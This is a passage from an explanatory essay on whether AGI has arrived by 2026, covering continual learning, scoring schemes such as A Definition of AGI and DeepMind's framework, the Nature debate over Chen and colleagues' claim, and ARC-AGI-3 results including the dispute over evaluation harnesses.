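Molaison's 27 years of learning before the operation don't distinguish him from a language model, which also acquired its knowledge before its learning stopped. A stronger objection to the comparison is that he hadn't lost all ability to learn. Over several days he got better at tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. A model whose internal numbers stay fixed doesn't improve between sessions even in this way. Molaison also depended on other people's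 care for the rest of his life.

His case shows that someone can be generally intelligent without forming new memories, but a system without continual learning may still be unable to match what a healthy adult gets done over weeks and months. On the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, a person with no memory storage could score at most 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with that score and zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. Whether continual learning is necessary therefore depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter is about outperforming people at work, much of which requires remembering what happened in previous weeks, whereas a definition that covers only reasoning at a given moment doesn't require continual learning.

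The usual remedy in 2026 is to give the model a file of notes, an approach Brockman defended in his Stratechery interview. Early in the year, Todd still estimated that models could learn from experience only within about a week's worth of context.

An agent with a good notebook should be able to recall the phone number, the limerick and the Oxford comma, since all three can be written down exactly. But continual learning also includes skill, which is harder to write down. Reading an experienced plumber's notes does not give an apprentice the plumber's skill. A reasonable test would be to give an agent the same kind of job twenty times and see whether it works faster and makes fewer mistakes by the end. If it does, Brockman is right that it hardly matters where the learning is stored. If it keeps making mistakes despite having notes on how to avoid them, it has not learned from those notes.

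As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers as it gains experience, which is closer to what happens in people. Such a module should be eligible for points under their rules because it would be part of the model. It is less clear whether a notebook would be eligible. They ban external tools, such as internet search, from the memory tests, but a notebook that comes with the product is arguably not external.

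### Objections to the score

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, finds that this approach benefits from taking its set of abilities from an established theory, so nobody arguing about AGI can redraw the set to suit a verdict. The paper's criticism is that Hendrycks and colleagues still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory to allow, and how to weight and combine the abilities, and that each decision can affect the result.

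Equal weights are easy to criticize because they make reacting quickly as important as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues defend them as a way of not taking sides. In people, scores for on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other tests, which would justify giving reasoning extra weight, but nobody knows whether this holds for AI. Moderate changes to the weights don't affect the result much. GPT-5 would score 63% (57 of 90 points) if memory storage didn't count at all, and 51% if it counted double and everything else shrank to make room. More extreme changes can alter the conclusion. GPT-5 scores 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone, so someone who thinks of intelligence as doing well at school could conclude from the same table that AGI had nearly arrived in 2025.

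Adding the scores together is harder to defend. A sum lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, but a weak ability may limit everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst parts. Using the lowest of the ten scores as the total, or multiplying the scores, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide the large improvement between them. Since no single number works well, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Few headlines include the profile, and a reader who sees only "57%" can't tell that one of the ten scores is zero.

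A deeper objection is that a theory about people may not apply to machines. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, g, to explain this. Statisticians measure the strength of g with principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. For people, this combination typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation.

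Krakauer treated language models as the test-takers. He collected published results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half the entries in his table were blank. Nineteen models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One combination of the five scores accounted for 90% of the variation among these models. Some of this was because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% when he removed the trend over time.

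He then looked at models released around the same time. The common factor captured 92% among those released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories had all been training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. Once he removed the common factor, models that were relatively strong in advanced science tended to be relatively weak at school arithmetic and programming.

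If this is right, AI systems can improve without becoming more general in the psychologist's sense, and a good result on one test now predicts good results on the others less reliably than before. But the evidence is thin. Each of the two periods included only seven models, the data end in December 2025, and a statistical check found no reliable second factor. All five benchmarks are also academic tests, so the study can't show whether vision or memory storage improves along with mathematics.

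An intelligence test for people can be short because human abilities correlate, so a few tasks can stand in for many. *A Definition of AGI* tests each ability separately and doesn't rely on this correlation, so Krakauer's results weaken it less than they might seem to. But the theory grouped mental abilities by how they vary among people, and a machine's abilities might fall into different groups or include some that no person has. Ten separate scores can show where a model falls short of a person, but they may not be the best description of the model itself.

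Krakauer also objects to testing models without tools, which he likens to testing a literate person while forbidding them to write. In his view, much of human thinking has long depended on writing, mathematics and institutions outside the brain. Hendrycks and colleagues ban tools because a tool can hide the weakness they are looking for. But an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a job needs a score with tools, since nobody would use the agent without them.

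### Google DeepMind's alternative

In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which also divides intelligence into ten abilities but handles several of these problems differently. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowing and controlling one's own thinking, such as judging how sure to be. Executive functions include planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two abilities, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

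Learning and memory have separate entries, so an agent that looked everything up in its notes could do well on memory and still do badly on learning. Mathematics has no entry of its own. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

They would also test a system as a whole, with its built-in tools. They admit it is odd that a model would then seem to become more intelligent when someone built it a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They prefer this approach because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and because a score for the bare model would be a poor guide to the product people use.

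A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of those people the system beats at each of the ten abilities. There would be no overall total, because a high total can hide a zero on one ability. A system below the median on even one ability would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. The tasks would be private and an outside party would check them, so a company could not easily train its model on the answers.

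So far this is a plan, and the three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to get such tests written.

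## The argument from broad performance, and the replies

The academics who argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields run from philosophy to machine learning. Their essay appeared in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra. Like the claims of 2023, it relies on the breadth of what models can do, but Chen and colleagues also argue about what should count as evidence. Their reasoning has four premises:

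1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking.
2. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, and they should judge machines the same way.
3. Current language models show the right behaviour across many fields, often at an expert level.
4. The things that models still lack, such as a body, are not essential to intelligence.

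If all four are true, current models have general intelligence. Critics have attacked every one.

### What general intelligence requires

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains the standard Chen and colleagues use for general intelligence. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, and no one can do every mental task, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine. The human brain is also only one possible design for a mind. Chen thinks that people confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. General intelligence has no exact threshold, so he and his colleagues rely on clear cases: people have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

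The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the definition is circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that takes intelligence. Replacing "cognitive" with a list of specific tasks, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues took from psychology, would easily fix this.

Deciding which failures to excuse is harder. As with Legg's minimal AGI, failures that most people share don't count against a model. But Todd's list of things that almost everyone did better than the models of early 2026 also includes running a vending machine when a customer is trying to cheat, and knowing how sure to be of a statement. Chen and colleagues answer that every kind of mind has gaps. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody considers people less intelligent because they can't. But Chen and colleagues define intelligence by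 the tasks that humans can do, so human failures at an octopus's tasks don't excuse a model's failures at human ones.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They cite Legg and Hutter and say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. The accusation is only partly fair. Chen's wording is close to Legg's "minimal AGI" and to a definition by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted by Todd, which requires a machine to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive things. Chen and colleagues differ from the older accounts mainly in the evidence they accept.

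### Behaviour as evidence

People infer that a colleague understands her work from what she says and does, without looking inside her head. In a passage that appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged the same way. They say that no single test is decisive, but "evidence accumulates".

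Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected in the comments below that article. In principle, a big enough table could list a sensible reply to everything anyone might type. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would behave intelligently, but the only intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table. Maudlin concludes that intelligence can't simply be a matter of behaviour.

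He also denies that treating people and machines differently is biased. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but if she learns that somebody has been making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, it is relevant that a speaker has a normal human brain and isn't getting answers from a phone.

The best reply to Maudlin is that suspicion is a reason to test more thoroughly. The shopper can cut the fruit open, and if it has seeds and juice and tastes right, she should stop doubting it. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a machine unlike a person could ever do well enough to persuade him. He said that output alone could not persuade him. His objection therefore doesn't depend on how well models perform, now or in the future.

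*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in *Nature*, distinguishes people from machines differently. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only available explanation for what people do, because nobody fully knows how the brain produces thought. Language models have a known mechanism, the statistical prediction of text, which he considers sufficient to explain their behaviour. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show that a system behaves in ways its known mechanism cannot explain.

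No machine could meet this requirement, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The brain might not meet it either. A mathematician would still be intelligent if neuroscientists worked out how her neurons produce a proof. Vannacci also treats knowing how developers train a model as the same as knowing what it has learned to do. Evolution shaped the brain by favouring survival and reproduction, but that doesn't explain how someone does long division. Leon Bergen told Erika Johnson that researchers have built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

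Another objection, from Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), is that engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat such text as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to distrust conversation as a test, but it has less force where success doesn't depend on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

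### The levels and the Turing test

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest, which they name after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at mathematical olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They say the leading models have reached the lower two levels, and that the superhuman level isn't necessary for general intelligence because hardly any person reaches it.

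Their evidence for the lowest level was a recent experiment from their own university. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; Benjamin Bergen, not Leon) ran the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the version Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A score of 50% means interrogators chose the machine as often as they chose the real person.

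| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

When prompted to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was human more often than the real people did. In the journal version, from May 2026, three systems were judged human at least 50% of the time when given a suitable prompt.

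The experiment shows that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short chat, but it is much weaker evidence of intelligence, as Jones and Bergen recognise. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received different instructions, which can't have doubled its intelligence. ELIZA, which mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Marcus and his co-authors add Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed an earlier version of the test by using conversational tricks on non-experts.

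Feser says that the whole essay amounts to an appeal to the Turing test, but this ignores the expert level. A gullible judge may help a machine pass a five-minute chat, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the judge. The more serious criticism of the expert level is that good test results may not carry over to other tasks. Marcus and his co-authors argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. They cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which medical models still answered accurately when key information was missing, which suggests they were getting the answers some other way. Small changes to the questions also made the models' performance unstable.

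They also cite economic evidence, which is weaker. Two of the studies are 2023 analyses of occupations, done before reasoning models existed. Another, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but a technology can be adopted slowly for many reasons. Chen and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, doubt that economic value is a good measure of intelligence.

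Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) explain how a good average can mislead in *On the Measure of a Model*. They plot a system's success rate against the difficulty of the task. Suppose tasks come in ten grades of difficulty. One system solves everything in grades 1 to 6 and nothing harder. Another solves everything in grades 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 but nothing in between. Both score 60%, but the first system's abilities are much easier to predict.

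Dhar and colleagues measure this by how widely a system's successes spread around their average difficulty. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread:

Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. With ten separate grades, the integral becomes a sum. S is about 4.2 for the system that solves grades 1 to 6 and about 8.8 for the system with the gap, which is therefore about half as general.

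Oddly, however, a system that could solve only grades 1 and 2 would have an S of about 0.7, which makes it about six times as general under this formula as the one that solves grades 1 to 6. Generality in this sense is useful only alongside a measure of task difficulty. Chen and colleagues need both measures because they claim breadth and depth, but the olympiad medals and examination results they cite are mostly evidence of depth in a few fields.

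### What models lack

Chen and colleagues also answer objections that language models lack things people have. Daily Nous quotes several of the answers, and philosophers in the comments, including Will Conner and Elisa Freschi, found most of the weak points in the table.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Weak point of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking had a body, and the objection is often about learning from one's surroundings, which doesn't require the ability to move |
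| Models have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked it a question, and could still count as intelligent | Many ordinary tasks require setting a new goal when circumstances change |
| Models have no internal picture of the world | A system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances differed | This treats correct predictions as enough, whatever produces them |
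| Models hallucinate | People have false memories and confidently believe them | An expert can usually say where her knowledge is shaky |
| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | This compares finished skill, and says nothing about how fast either player would learn another game |

The answer about bodies is the strongest of these if the definition covers only mental tasks. Daniel Story, another commenter, says Chen's definition covers more than that, because he counts control of one's movements as a cognitive ability. A radio-using alien without a body could therefore be intelligent and still not meet the definition. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their own definition to non-physical tasks.

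The last two rows matter more because they affect ordinary work. A person who makes mistakes but knows which answers to double-check is much more useful than one who is equally sure of everything. A system that needs an enormous number of examples to learn each new task will do badly at tasks nobody prepared it for, even if it eventually masters every one. These weaknesses would limit how many human tasks a model can do, which is what the definition measures, though they would not prove that it has no intelligence.

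### Is "statistical approximation" a testable claim?

Marcus and his co-authors mainly argue that Chen and colleagues mistake "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" for intelligence. They mean that a model can produce what an intelligent person would say by learning patterns in text, without having the mental abilities that the person used. Whether any observation could count against this claim depends on how one interprets it.

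On one reading, nothing that works by statistical approximation is intelligent, whatever it does, so no test result could refute the claim. Feser openly takes a position of this kind. He compares AI with stage magic, where everyone knows that the magician's methods can't produce real magic, however good the trick. In his view a computer responds only to the physical form of its symbols, not their meaning, and he calls this a conceptual point, not a competing explanation of the evidence. He notes that programs sometimes mishandle an unusual use of a word, but adds that fixing such errors would only make the simulation more convincing. The errors therefore can't support his view, since he wouldn't count their absence against it.

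Feser's argument also seems to imply that brains don't grasp meaning, because neurons respond only to electrical and chemical signals. Feser can accept this because he believes that the human intellect is not physical, but many critics would not. A critic who thinks that the brain does all of a person's thinking needs some other way to distinguish brains from computers.

On the other reading, the claim is a prediction that systems of this kind will do well in familiar conditions and break down when conditions change. Most of the evidence from Marcus and his co-authors fits this reading. In one classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even if they had never seen it before, but they had not necessarily acquired any ability beyond that task. More recently, Loru and colleagues asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The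 ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material they were given included warnings that it was uncertain.

This study undermines another statement by Marcus and his co-authors, that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into the process behind it. The researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, namely each judge's confidence and stated reasons. So behaviour can reveal a good deal about the process if tests measure more than the final answer.

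Read as a prediction, the claim could also turn out to be wrong. It would be doubtful if models did about as well on problems unlike any in their training data as on familiar ones, and grew less confident as the evidence got worse. The news study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it would need to be repeated with current ones.

### Two systems with the same answers

Suppose two machines do addition. One stores the answers to all one million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. The other adds column by column and carries. Every test so far has used numbers below 1,000, and both have answered every question correctly.

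A sum with four-digit numbers would separate them immediately, because the memoriser has no stored answer. Memorising more would not be enough, since numbers of up to 20 digits would require 10⁴⁰ answers, more than anyone could store. Maudlin says the size of such a table is irrelevant to his argument, and this is right if he means only to show that behaviour can't define intelligence. But size matters when testing a real machine, because its storage is limited. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system of manageable size can produce mostly good output, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

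Real language models are harder to classify because they don't simply look up stored answers. A memoriser that adapted its answer from the most similar sum it knew might get many four-digit sums right, especially those without carrying. A good test would therefore use problems where the most similar familiar sum suggests the wrong answer, such as 4,999,987 + 15, where carrying changes almost every digit. The tester could also reword the problem, which would give less trouble to someone who had learned the rule. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks why language models sometimes answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another.

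A tester who can open the machines could also tell them apart by damaging them. Deleting one stored answer from the memoriser would spoil only that sum, while breaking the other machine's carrying mechanism would spoil every sum that involves carrying.

These tests would show which machine uses a general rule, but that machine is a pocket calculator, which Chen and colleagues rightly say lacks general intelligence. A rule can be general within its subject and useless outside it. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who designs a robot to excel at handball and badminton. The robot fails at polo, which the engineer had not planned for. It could fail at polo even if it followed perfectly general rules for the other two games.

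A test of general intelligence therefore has to include unfamiliar tasks whose rules the system must work out for itself, with little practice and no help from the designer. ARC-AGI-3 is one attempt at such a test. A system that kept succeeding at these tasks would be doing what Marcus and his co-authors say is missing, regardless of how it learned to do so.

### Words and facts

The disputes over unfamiliar tasks and over whether models can identify their own likely errors are factual, so experiments can settle them without a definition of intelligence. Dhar and colleagues would go further and replace the question of whether a model is intelligent with measurements of how many kinds of task it does and how reliably.

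Whether a machine needs a body or goals of its own to count as intelligent is mostly a question about words. Feser and Maudlin also raise a philosophical question about what thinking is, and neither man would change his mind because of a model's test scores. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, points out that Chen and colleagues shift between terms, from "general intelligence", which they attribute to every person, to "AGI", which has its own history. Some definitions of AGI require better results than most workers could manage, so a reader could agree that models have the general intelligence of an ordinary person and still deny that they are AGI.

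The choice of word has practical effects too. In the February 2026 post *AGI is Here*, a programmer applied the label to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, then the newest models. The programmer called them "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the name, and hoped that the announcement would alarm people into acting on the risks. Todd expects the opposite. If people hear that AGI has arrived and see that life is much the same, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for more capable systems. Salvaggio worries that the label will make people trust the systems too much, because many will take it to mean that a machine is aware of what it knows.

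## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose one person plays chess well after a hundred games and another needs a million games to play equally well. The first would probably do much better at a new board game, so Chollet would call that person more intelligent. He argued that a developer can get a machine to almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or hand-written rules. The machine's performance then reflects what the developer put in, and is a poor guide to how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

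Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consisted of puzzles in which the solver had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The best model now scores above 95% on both. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that such puzzles may be well represented in training data. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code without being given it.

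### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games made by hand by designers at ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits for each move. A model is told only how to enter a move, that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

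In a public game called cd82, one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player has to copy a pattern shown at the top left. The game comes with no instructions, so the player has to press keys and watch what changes, guess what counts as winning, plan a series of moves, and change the guess if the plan doesn't work. The first level is easy, but later ones combine several rules. The designers ban letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also require that a million random moves not win any level after the first, so luck doesn't help much.

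People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. ARC Prize maintains that the text format isn't what holds models back, because a model given the right hand-written strategy can win through the same interface. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, determines the scores.

ARC Prize counts moves but not thinking, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each move. The score for a level compares the model's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

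S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Moves made to learn how the game works also count, so long exploration lowers the score. ARC Prize ends an attempt at a level once the model has made five times the human median number of moves.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, which makes 15 in all. The score for the game is:

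E = min(C/15, (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + 3×S₃ + 4×S₄ + 5×S₅)/15)

C is the total weight of the levels the model completed, and S is zero for any level it didn't complete. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes three in the baseline number of moves gets 40%, while one that finishes all five in twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. The total score is the average over all the games.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for one level. Its text caps the score at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. Under either cap, a model can offset slow levels with fast ones, so it can score 100% in total without matching the baseline on every level.

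### From 0.50% to 100%

The scores below are for 55 "semi-private" games. ARC Prize doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them through AI companies' servers to test the companies' models, so there is a small risk of leaks. The two harnesses in the table differ in how much a model can remember from one move to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
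| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March launch, according to the April revision of the paper. The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.95%. That matches its score with the Provider Adapter, so the later models probably had similar help.

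Many other models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, although they got 89% and 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of their games and reasoning.

The models' most common failure was to identify what a key did without working out how to use it to solve the game. In cd82, Opus had identified the bucket's rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never used them together to copy the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout.

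Sometimes a model won a level despite getting the game's rules wrong. Opus cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves while acting as if a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking targets.

Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often came up with the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

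AI coding assistants did the first pass of this analysis, and a person checked their findings. The comments from GPT-5.5 came from a separate run, because the model didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary one. The harness may also have caused some of the failures. If it erased the reasoning behind a conclusion, GPT-5.5 would have had to redo that reasoning on the next move.

### The harness dispute

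OpenAI made this complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models reason privately before they reply. The official harness, now called the Standard harness, kept each visible reply, including any notes the model had left itself, but discarded the private reasoning after every move. When the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 pictures at most.

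The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, replacing a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

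| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because without it the model reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness kept. The 96.7% in the bottom row is also surprising. With reasoning switched off, there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain may come from how the adapter handles long histories.

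The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize has two main reasons for keeping the Standard harness. It told The Decoder in July that a shared set-up without any provider's special settings makes comparisons fair. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to win with this harness, since it supplies all the information the model needs and the model only has to decide what to write down.

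Harnesses can also contain their designers' intelligence. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but ARC Prize doesn't verify self-reported scores by default.

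OpenAI answers that it trains and sells its models for use with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness tests a setup its customers don't use. The adapter was also about 3.7 times faster than the Standard harness. It preserves and shortens the model's earlier output and adds no advice about how to play, so it isn't specialised for these games, although Live Science describes it as specialised software that rival developers can't use.

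Astra deserves credit for its score with the adapter, but part of the credit for a score with a game-specific harness belongs to the harness's designer. By the same standard, a student who used notes she took during an exam would deserve credit for her answers, but she would deserve much less if a teacher who had seen the questions wrote the notes.

ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter gives a model something similar. A person in the Standard harness would forget her thoughts after every move and have to rely on her notes and a record of recent play. Some people would still do well, and writing good notes is a useful skill, but few would accept the result as a measure of how fast they learn. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do as a product, though the Standard score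 is better for comparing models.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A fair human comparison would be a programmer who could also write and run code during the game.

### How well people do

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

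Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered the game for the test if at least two of them finished every level. In many of the games, six or more people finished every level. "100%" therefore means that some people can finish each game, even if most who try it fail.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when there is an even number of people. The average score across all testers is lower than the baseline's 100% because it includes people who gave up. Someone who stops after two of five levels gets at most 20%, and someone who finishes slowly loses credit because of the squaring. The forum user momom2 criticised the paper for counting the baseline as 100% without analysing how the average person scored.

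OpenAI benefits from a low human average, but it based its estimate on ARC Prize's gameplay logs, which others can check. It gave the estimate alongside scores for the public games. The private games are harder, so the human average on them may be even lower.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presents data from 458 participants as evidence that AGI had not yet arrived. The 100% figure showed that models were failing at games that some untrained people could win. But the human average is more relevant to Legg's minimal AGI, which is about what people can typically do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below that average even with OpenAI's settings, and Astra scores far above it.

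With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The testers may not have been trying to save moves, since they received $5 for each game they solved but nothing extra for using fewer moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

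ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove this ability, and it repeated this when Astra saturated it. The games have fixed rules and goals, while in ordinary work goals can change halfway through and often nothing signals that the job is done. The human testers typically spent about seven minutes on a game, so success is weak evidence that a model can keep improving at a job for months, which requires continual learning.

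The score also doesn't account for what a model practised before the test. Developers could have a model invent thousands of similar games, solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of such training, and it raised no suspicion of it in its analysis of Astra. But if Astra had trained on a million similar games, its low move counts would be weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, like those of the slow chess learner playing a variant of chess.

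Because ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score is weak evidence that it improves on GPT-6 Astra. Both models scored 53 on an index of coding ability. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that the newer model interrupts long jobs with strange questions and repeats steps. These complaints are anecdotal, but ARC-AGI-3 would not rule out such faults.

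Even so, Astra needed fewer exploratory moves than people, whereas the test's designers had predicted that models would need many more, even in games the models could win. In its notes, Astra also turned a set of rules into a plan, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do. In one game it recorded the length of each moving part and listed, in order, the changes to make.

Marcus and his co-authors predicted that systems of this kind would break down in unfamiliar conditions. Unless hidden practice explains the scores, the best models no longer break down in short games with fixed rules. This conclusion doesn't depend on the adapter, because Astra also won many of the games in the Standard harness, where the best model had scored 0.50% six months earlier.

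## Results in mathematics and science that few or no experts could match

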